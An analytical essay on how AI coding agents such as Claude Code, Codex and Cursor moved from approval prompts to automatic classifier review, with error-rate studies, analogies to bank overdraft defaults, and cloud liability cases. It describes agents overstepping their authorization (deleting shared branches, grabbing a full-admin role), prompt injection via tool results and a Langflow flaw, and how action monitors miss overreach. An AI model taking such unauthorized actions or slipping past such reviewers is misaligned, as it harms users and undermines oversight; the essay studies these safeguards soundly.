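When auto mode appeared in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default "purposefully conservative" and safe. But developers couldn't give Claude a large task and walk away, because it kept stopping for approval, so some turned on bypass mode instead. Anthropic offered auto mode as an optional middle ground between the two, and still advised developers to use it in isolated environments.

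The table shows how auto mode spread, based on Anthropic's *What's new*, its changelog and its announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March | Optional preview, first on the Team plan |
| May and June | Pro subscribers and customers of other cloud providers can turn it on |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 28 | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
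| Late October | Planned default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

A week before the August change took effect, Anthropic gave its reasons and most of its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It recommended there that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but it didn't repeat the March advice about isolated environments. Hall confirmed the change in *PSA* (2026) on the day it took effect.

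Sessions still start with manual approval in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Agent SDK runs with no mode set now start that way too, although in earlier versions some could start in auto mode.

### What people did with the old default

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of the plans it presented before starting a task. Anthropic thinks many people were approving prompts by reflex, which is plausible, but the gap between the two rates doesn't prove it. Even a careful user would approve most prompts, because a single command, such as one that runs the tests, is usually fine, while a plan has many parts that someone might want to change.

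Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users, in which case almost everyone with a rule had a broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half did.

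Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some may have done so only once, but 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where the restrictive default had no effect.

People also loosened their settings as they gained experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic described this as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

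These users still supervised Claude. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new ones. Watching and interrupting may be a better use of a developer's time than approving every step, but an interruption can come too late to stop an action that nobody can undo.

### Approval fatigue in other studies

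Smaller studies support Anthropic's account of how people treat prompts. Before an experiment, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 AI agent users about their habits. Only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Permission prompts don't always protect users' files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but even a careful reader can't tell whether it is safe because the prompt doesn't show what the script does.

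People also seem to become less careful when they review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The rise followed the reviewers' experience more than the calendar date, so improvements in the agents' code probably don't fully explain it. In the same projects, approval rates for pull requests written by people fell.

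### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, because a developer can usually inspect and undo them later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside that folder.

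In auto mode, Claude Code still applies a user's narrow allow rules but ignores broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Those broad rules would let the most dangerous commands run without review.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

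The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise the model considers the same information again, reasoning through the case before it decides. The first stage keeps most reviews fast, and the second corrects many of the first stage's false alarms.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent finds several on the shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

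Other default rules cover sending private data outside the project, changing production systems, turning off security logs and altering the agent's own permissions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these limits. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. The March version ended the run in that case, but Claude Code now refuses the action and lets Claude continue.

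Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish any code. The classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block such actions, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time. If Claude Code condenses the history and drops that message, the limit no longer applies. Yue lost her instruction to OpenClaw the same way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

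### What the March error rates mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and sent them to the second stage, which cleared most of them. The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

Forty interruptions are far fewer than most people would get from manual approval, and each usually requires only a second attempt. But if errors were independent, a session with 26 ordinary actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reported that about 10% of its sessions included a block. False alarms alone could produce a figure that high, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful.

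The second test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and 81% of the unauthorized actions got through. The paper treats this as a result for a different workload, not a contradiction of Anthropic's figure.

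The two error rates apply to different groups of actions, so they can't simply be added. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every 10,000 actions go too far. The classifier would stop about eight of them, miss about two, and wrongly block about 40 ordinary actions. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, but it would still prevent most of the harm.

Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So people had already caught some of them, and the classifier may have missed a few of those. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The figures are also out of date, because the March classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the current one uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has added many rules since.

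### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

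The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
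| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If people and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. So keeping the old prompts alongside the classifier would have added little protection. But people might do better if they saw only a few prompts, as Chrome users did with rare security warnings.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, although people whose sessions ran longer may have differed in other ways.

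Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and they had no data to lose. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Developers working on their own systems might refuse more, but they would have to refuse more than six times as many to match the classifier, so the study's artificial setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

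### How well people do with fewer, clearer prompts

An experiment by a researcher outside Anthropic suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry and analyzed results from 113 of them. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in ordinary language.

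Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Most approved one of them, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might want an assistant to make. They blocked about two-thirds of the other six.

This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the actions in Yan's study were milder, the participants saw only 18 prompts, and the study took about 11 minutes. Still, the result shows that 13.6% is not a general measure of human judgement. A support clerk who saw a few clear prompts about large refunds might review them quite well.

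In a second group, a model allowed eight ordinary actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant for a decision, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven. Claude Code's classifier instead blocks any action it flags and instructs the agent to find another way, so a tired user can't approve the action by reflex.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of these categories of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40% of excessive actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

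### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how much harm each session had caused and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as serious harm.

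Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested. This answers part of the objection to the tester study, because these sessions involved people's own projects and real damage.

But Anthropic didn't randomly assign people to the two modes. Auto mode was still optional, and people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing safer work. Anthropic had advised them to use it in isolated environments, where there is less to destroy. Auto mode also required newer models, which may make fewer serious mistakes in any mode.

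The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, and ten in each mode caused serious harm. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer, but longer sessions also give an agent more opportunities to do damage. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions behind either figure, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

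A randomized trial would give a better answer. Before changing the default for everyone, Anthropic could have left some new users on manual approval for a few weeks and compared the harm across all sessions, flagged or not.

### Who the new default affects

Users who start Claude Code in bypass mode with a command or a personal setting stay in that mode after the update. Some of them see a one-time prompt to change their saved default to auto mode, but the setting stays the same if they decline. The change therefore doesn't automatically protect the people who most need a check.

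The switch to auto mode mainly affects people who had kept the ask-first default. Those with broad allow rules get more protection, because auto mode sets those rules aside. Those who approved every prompt without reading it probably get more protection too. The few who read each command carefully may lose some protection unless they switch back by pressing Shift+Tab.

Under the old default, many new users would have become annoyed by the prompts and eventually switched to bypass mode. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were already moving toward bypass mode. If the new default keeps users from switching, it could reduce harm even though the classifier misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic hasn't said whether the share of sessions in bypass mode has fallen since August.

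Anthropic also encourages users to switch away from manual approval. In recent versions of Claude Code, most prompts for shell commands include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who is tired of clicking can stop most of the prompts with one more click. This is much safer than a button for bypass mode, but it makes manual approval harder to stick with in the long term.

### Outside comment and Anthropic's own interest

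Simon Willison accepted most of the argument in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), writing that confirmation fatigue was real and that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that the classifier had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

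Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. It also commissioned tests by two outside companies and used one of those tests to improve the classifier. But Anthropic paid for those tests and the tester study, and it selected the production data, so Willison's request for independent confirmation is reasonable.

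Anthropic also gains when agents run longer without stopping. It says auto mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical for tasks that take hours, and that Team and Enterprise users who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive already, and more pull requests may not mean more useful work. Longer runs can also mean larger bills for customers who pay by use. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier a week before auto mode became the default, which removed one reason to turn it off.

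## Do restrictive defaults survive commercial pressure?

Anthropic can earn more when Claude Code runs longer without stopping, and it also decides whether Claude Code stops to ask for approval. Other companies that sell coding agents are in a similar position. In the few cases with a public record, vendors have kept or tightened restrictions that rarely interrupt users, and have started replacing frequent approval prompts with automatic checks. Competition probably contributed, but most of the evidence for that is anecdotal.

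### A default that banks talked customers out of

*When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the law professor Lauren Willis, examines a protective default that failed because the companies administering it profited when customers gave it up. Willis calls a default "sticky" if more people keep it than would otherwise choose it, and "slippery" if fewer people keep it than its designers intended.

Her main case is a US rule from 2010. Until then, when a customer had too little money for a cash withdrawal or debit card payment, many banks let it go through and charged an overdraft fee. The rule let banks charge this fee only to customers who had agreed to the overdraft service, so banks declined everyone else's payments without charging them. Regulators cited the research on retirement saving and expected most customers to keep the default.

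Banks had a strong reason to persuade customers to leave the restrictive default, because these overdrafts had brought in an estimated $20 billion in 2009. At banks studied in 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

The banks concentrated on customers who overdrew often. At a set of large banks, 15% of all accounts had agreed to the overdraft service by the end of 2010, compared with 45% among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of the year. At the banks that enrolled the most customers, it was 66%. By 2012, some large banks were enrolling more than half of their new customers.

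Willis describes how banks persuaded customers to opt in to overdraft coverage. Banks mailed stamped postcards with a box to tick, and some stationed employees at cash machines. New customers had to tick a box to accept or decline the service, so they couldn't keep the default by doing nothing. Before the opt-in rule took effect, banks told existing customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, which made opting in look like keeping things as they were.

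Almost half of the people who agreed to overdraft service said they did so partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, though no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey of people who had paid a fee for this service in the previous year, more than half didn't think they had ever agreed to it.

More than 75% of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee, which means many customers had given up a default they said they preferred. Willis doesn't claim that everyone who gave it up was worse off.

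She concludes that people are likely to opt out of a protective default when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm can reach them while they are choosing, the choice is confusing, and they have no firm preference. People who are confused or have weak preferences usually keep the default, but they are also easier to persuade. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, make a related theoretical argument that when the options are hard to learn about, people may opt out without understanding what they are giving up.

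A similar default prevented credit card companies from charging customers a fee for exceeding their credit limit unless they had consented. Other rules capped the fee at about $35 a month, and most companies decided that trying to get customers' consent wasn't worth it. The cap seems to have protected the default by removing most of the profit from getting customers to give it up.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reports that banks began cutting overdraft fees after it started a campaign against such charges, saving customers $6 billion a year. Customers still paid more than $5.8 billion in overdraft and bounced-payment fees in 2023. Consent also remained a problem. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024) explained that if a bank charged an overdraft fee without adequate records of the customer's consent, this could help prove that the bank had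 broken the rule.

### Where agent vendors differ from banks

The law imposed the overdraft default on banks, but agent vendors choose their own defaults and can change them at any time. Vendors also have mixed interests, because longer runs can bring in more money but an agent that deletes a customer's database brings bad publicity.

Agent defaults are also less likely to last because many developers want fewer prompts and would remove them without encouragement, whereas bank customers mostly said they wanted the protection. With agents, the vendor and the user may both want to loosen the default, and the people it protects, such as the refund shop's customers, have no say.

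Vendors also write the approval prompt, so each time an agent stops for permission, they can use it to offer the user a mode with fewer prompts, as Anthropic does in Claude Code.

### Why the market may not reward safety

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecure products often result from companies responding sensibly to their markets. A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and users find it hard to switch. A company that gains an early lead may therefore keep it for years, so it makes sense to ship quickly and fix security later.

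The company also has to attract developers, who write the programs that attract everyone else. Anderson argued that Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security because "mandatory security would subtract value" by making those developers' work harder. Developers who build agents are in the same position in the market for agent SDKs.

Buyers also have trouble recognizing a safe product. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which sellers offer 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that most software users similarly can't tell good security from bad, so developers aren't paid for improving it.

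A developer comparing two SDKs can find out in an afternoon which one gets a refund agent working first, but can't see how many fraudulent refunds each would prevent over the next year. If both SDKs are free, they compete largely on convenience, so the one with restrictive defaults looks worse.

But Anderson's argument implies that vendors may tighten their defaults later, once customers have too much invested to leave. Microsoft did this with Windows, introducing Vista's prompts when its market position was already secure. Buyers can also get some of the information they lack from published security flaws. Both points help explain why two agent frameworks became stricter.

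### AutoGen and LangChain tightened

Microsoft's AutoGen lets agents write and run code. Until January 2024, it ran that code directly on the user's computer by default. AutoGen's *Code execution in docker* (2024) announced that version 0.2.8 would instead start a Docker container for the code and shut it down afterwards. AutoGen's developers said they made the change because new users could easily overlook the risk, and didn't mention an incident.

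If Docker isn't running, AutoGen now stops with an error. Users can start Docker or set `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to `False`, which turns off the container for all their agents. For users who haven't installed Docker, changing the setting is much quicker. AutoGen's developers deliberately made opting out easy, because they mainly wanted users to think about the risk before accepting it. They gave no figures on how many users kept the container.

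LangChain made builders accept the risk explicitly. Some of its agents answer questions about a table of data by writing and running Python code, which a builder might not realize. In 2024, Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* changed these agents so that they do not start unless the builder sets `allow_dangerous_code=True`. In the error message, LangChain explains why and says that safe use requires a sandbox. LangChain's *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* added a similar flag for tools that send web requests.

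LangChain's history fits Anderson's account of shipping first. LangChain said it began as a highly experimental project and included risky features because they were pushing the boundary of what was possible. As it matured, it moved every component with a CVE (an entry in the public catalog of security flaws) into a separate package.

LangChain tightened another default after someone found a flaw in how it loads saved objects. It stopped reading secrets, such as passwords, from the computer's settings automatically, and limited the kinds of object it would load. According to *PYSEC-2026-373*, an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, most users didn't need to change anything. Such a default should last because few people have a reason to turn it off.

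Langflow is an agent-building tool that uses LangChain. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Langflow's developers hardcoded the dangerous-code flag as `allow_dangerous_code=True` in their component for reading CSV files. An attacker could use prompt injection to run any command on the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Langflow fixed it in version 1.8.0.

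LangChain kept its restrictive default throughout, but Langflow's developers had opted out of it on behalf of all their users, who had no chance to read the warning. A vendor can therefore keep shipping a restrictive default that no longer protects many downstream users.

### Codex kept its sandbox and changed the reviewer

In early 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked by default in a sandbox that limited where it could write files and blocked network access, and it needed the user's approval to do anything outside it. OpenAI recommended that Codex start with read-only permission in folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo.

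In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers the approval prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the prompts were frustrating users and creating new risks. Some people switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python". One had told Codex that it could always start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

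The researchers also gave a commercial reason, which was that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask for permission to fetch google.com. To show what Auto-review changes, they describe 10,000 actions inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review needed | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
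| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

The reviewer approved about 99% of requests that users had also approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but not that its approvals were safe, because OpenAI's researchers say that people approve commands they don't understand. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of actions that went beyond the task. It also blocked 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks in three categories and 90.2% across all categories, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious. OpenAI also found ways to mislead the reviewer and warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

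The researchers call Auto-review "a safer default", but OpenAI didn't make it the default at first. In May, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex still sent requests to the user unless someone changed the setting. In August, OpenAI added `--approve-for-me`, a quicker way to turn on Auto-review from the command line. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the same release stopped Codex from using credentials in projects the user hadn't marked as trusted.

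Later that month, OpenAI removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut that let Codex work in its sandbox without asking for approval. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that many people used it in scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended, although Codex's help text didn't list it. Users can still turn off prompts through the approval policy. OpenAI also fixed the sandbox on Linux and Windows so that it blocks the agent from forbidden paths.

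OpenAI therefore made approval easier to delegate while making the sandbox stricter. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the network and file limits stay the same whoever reviews the requests.

### Cursor's pre-ticked box

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar change but pushed users harder to accept it. Its *Agent Sandboxing* describes a sandbox, introduced in version 2.0, where commands could write only to the open project and a temporary folder and couldn't use the network. The agent needed approval only to work outside the sandbox.

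Cursor's sandbox mode ignored the user's list of commands that could run without approval, because the company meant the sandbox to replace the list. In the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, one user called this "a huge step back" and wanted to decide when the agent asked for approval, with or without a sandbox.

Version 3.6 added a classifier to this arrangement. In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the user's list run immediately, and others run in the sandbox if they can. The classifier reviews the rest and can allow a call, tell the agent to try something else, or ask the user. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), by June 23, 2026, Cursor's documentation called Auto-review the default and described the lists and classifier as best-effort protections, not hard security boundaries.

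Cursor then encouraged people who had chosen the stricter Allowlist mode to switch to Auto-review. It added an "Enable Auto-review" box to the approval prompt and ticked it in advance. A user who pressed Enter to approve one command also changed the mode for every later command. Boudreaux complained about this on the company's forum in *Run mode not respected*, and an employee replied that the box was "an intentional nudge".

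In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported restoring the Allowlist setting at least ten times and said that one of the commands that ran without approval had deleted a database. That account is unconfirmed, but Cursor's reply confirmed that the box could change the setting in this way.

Like the banks in their marketing, Cursor treated something users did for another reason as consent. But Cursor's users could refuse more easily, because Cursor saved their choice if they unticked the box once, and a menu option removed the suggestion entirely. The company also argued that Auto-review was safer for most Allowlist users, who clicked "Run" on every command without thinking.

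That may be true of many of them, judging by Anthropic's experiment with professional testers. But someone who restores a setting ten times plainly wants to keep it. Cursor could still have encouraged careless users to switch by asking one separate question about the mode, with no answer preselected.

### Did competition cause these changes?

Anthropic introduced its classifier in March 2026, OpenAI followed in April, and Cursor had made its own version the default by June. Three rival products changed in the same way within about three months, which suggests that competition mattered. But models may also have become good enough at reviewing actions around that time, and each company could see its own users approving prompts carelessly.

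The best evidence would be figures on how many builders leave a product because its approval prompts are too frequent, but nobody seems to have published any. The documented switching happens within products, when people turn on Full Access or bypass mode. A user who can turn off every prompt has little reason to change vendors over them, so offering that option may reduce the pressure on a restrictive default.

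Some commercial pressure also favors restriction. Boudreaux warned that ignoring a customer's security settings could lead companies to stop using Cursor. This is one user's comment, but when a business bans a tool, the vendor may lose many paying users.

Vendors' productivity claims don't settle the question either. OpenAI's figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops measures interruptions, not finished work. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review accounts for most of the tokens (units of text) its own staff use in the Codex desktop app. But long unattended runs use more tokens, so a minority of employees could account for most of that use, and employees may behave differently from customers.

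Large organizations seem to have won a delay. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers so that administrators could review it first, but about six weeks later it made auto mode the default for their interactive sessions too. Administrators can still enforce stricter rules, which may be all that most of them want. If so, demand from large buyers may keep strict settings available but not keep them as the default.

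Similar choices by rival vendors are also weak evidence of their reasons. Wang and colleagues showed only that approval prompts had earlier spread among vendors, but they took this as a sign that the vendors had learned from experience to trust people over automatic checks.

### Erosion, survival or a change of form

Restrictive defaults erode in some cases but not all. Anthropic and Cursor stopped asking users to approve many actions, Langflow switched off LangChain's protection, and Google still allows third-party cookies. But AutoGen and LangChain made their defaults stricter, and OpenAI tightened the Codex sandbox while it was trying to reduce interruptions.

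The starting points explain part of this difference. AutoGen and LangChain began with almost no restrictions, so they had room to add more, while the coding tools began by asking permission for many actions. Several of these products have moved towards letting an agent work freely inside a limited space and checking what it does outside that space.

Frequent prompts therefore seem to be giving way to sandboxes and automatic review. Whether this makes people safer depends on how carefully they were reading the prompts. The change can also leave users with less say. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to rely on automatic reviewers that users could barely inspect or control.

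Restrictive defaults seem more likely to last under the conditions in the table. A case fits this pattern if the condition held and the default lasted, or if neither happened.

| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that don't fit, or are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely interrupts ordinary work | LangChain's limit on reading secrets; the Codex sandbox; Claude Code's old prompts, which were frequent and gave way | AutoGen's container, because nobody has published how many users kept it |
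| The vendor gains little when people leave it | Credit-card limits, where a cap removed most of the gain; overdrafts, where banks gained a lot | Elasticsearch, whose developer had sold security features but later made them free and turned them on |
| The easiest exception is a narrow one | Office macros, which people can unblock one file at a time; Cursor's Allowlist, which one click could replace | AutoGen again, because one setting turns off every container |
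| The people at risk, or someone acting for them, must agree before it goes | LangChain's dangerous-code flag, which Langflow set for all its users | Overdrafts, where customers agreed but often didn't understand |
| Outsiders can see when it is missing | LangChain and Langflow, which both acted on published flaws | MongoDB, which took years to respond to public counts of open databases |

None of these conditions is enough on its own to keep a restrictive default in place. For example, blocking third-party cookies would have inconvenienced Chrome's users little, but Google gave up the plan. The cases are also a biased sample, because a vendor that explains a change in public is easier to study than one that quietly loosens a setting.

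I derived the conditions from most of these same cases, so a good fit proves little.

New cases will be a better test, and Codex should provide one. If interruptions matter as much as the first condition implies, OpenAI will eventually make Auto-review the default for approval requests while keeping network access off. If Codex still sends those requests to users a year from now, and most users haven't switched modes, then defaults that prompt users frequently are more durable than the evidence from other coding tools suggests.

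The conditions favor a daily limit on the shop's refunds over a pause before each one, because the clerk would rarely reach a sensible limit. The shop could also raise the limit for a busy week instead of removing it.

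## Who bears the cost when builders change the defaults?

The shop can remove a daily refund limit as easily as raise it, and it has less reason to keep one if someone else pays when things go wrong. In three large disputes over cloud services, the businesses using the service have paid nearly all the money on public record, and the vendors tightened their defaults afterwards. Contracts for agents mostly put the cost on the builder too, although new EU law and some American lawsuits could move part of it to vendors.

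### When loosening a setting pays

A simple model shows why this matters. Let b be what a builder gains in a year by loosening a setting, p the added probability of harm that year, H the cost of that harm to everyone, and s the share that the builder pays. A builder who considers only money will loosen the setting when

b > s × p × H

but society as a whole gains only when

b > p × H

The numbers in this example are invented. The refund agent can now answer customers as well, and it asks the clerk to approve every refund and reply. Her 300 prompts a day take ten seconds each, or 50 minutes in total. At $24 an hour over 300 working days, turning the prompts off saves $6,000 a year. It also adds a 5% chance that a malicious email gets the agent to send out order records, which criminals use to defraud customers. That would cost $200,000, of which the shop would pay 30%.

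| Expected effect over a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clerk's time saved | +$6,000 |
| Harm paid for by the shop | −$3,000 |
| Harm borne by customers | −$7,000 |
| Total | −$4,000 |

The shop gains $3,000 and its customers lose $7,000. The shop would keep the prompts only if it had to pay for more than 60% of the harm.

The shop's share of the loss, s, depends on what goes wrong. If the agent overpays refunds from the shop's own account, s is close to 1 and the shop has a strong reason to be careful. If the agent leaks addresses, most of the loss falls on other people. The shop's assets also limit s, because a shop with only $50,000 can't pay more than a quarter of a $200,000 loss, whatever a court orders.

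Nobody has a good estimate of p for agents, and p depends on how well the old setting worked. If the clerk was already approving every prompt by reflex, turning the prompts off adds very little risk, and the shop is right to save her the 50 minutes.

### Capital One and Amazon's metadata service

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal information of about 98 million Americans who had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank kept the data on servers it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

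Each AWS server can query a metadata service at a fixed address for information about itself, including temporary credentials that give access to other parts of the customer's account. The original version of the service answered any request from the server. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an outsider tricks the server into making the request and returning the response.

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate Amazon over the Capital One theft. They argued that Amazon knew or should have known about this kind of attack and "shares some responsibility" for the theft, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. They also said that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections and that a researcher had recommended similar ones to Amazon in August 2018, according to CIO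 Dive. Amazon replied that the technique was only one of many steps in the attack and that the hacker could have used another, according to PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*. It blamed the bank's own errors. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case.

The OCC (2020), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for being slow to correct the problems. American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million* reports that the bank also agreed to pay that amount to the people affected, or just under $2 each. Capital One and Amazon both denied liability, but Edwards (2021) reports that the settlement also released Amazon from the negligence claims.

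Capital One couldn't have avoided the attack by choosing a safer version of the service, because Amazon didn't release one until November 2019, four months after the bank announced the theft. The new version requires a program to get a token before it can request data, which a tricked server usually can't do. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that the new version would become the default for new types of server from mid-2024, nearly five years after its launch. Customers can still turn the old version on.

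Most customers didn't switch on their own in the meantime. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 32% of AWS servers enforced the new version in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that about half did a year later, with older servers lagging behind.

### Power Apps portals

Microsoft's Power Apps lets organizations build websites with little programming. The security company UpGuard found that many of these sites were publishing private records, including vaccination appointments and Social Security numbers. Its *By Design* (2021) counts 38 million records across 47 organizations, among them American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself.

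Two settings together caused this. A builder could turn on a data feed that let other programs read a list. Separate permissions controlled who could read the list, but Microsoft had turned those off by default for every list. A builder who turned on the feed and did nothing else published the data.

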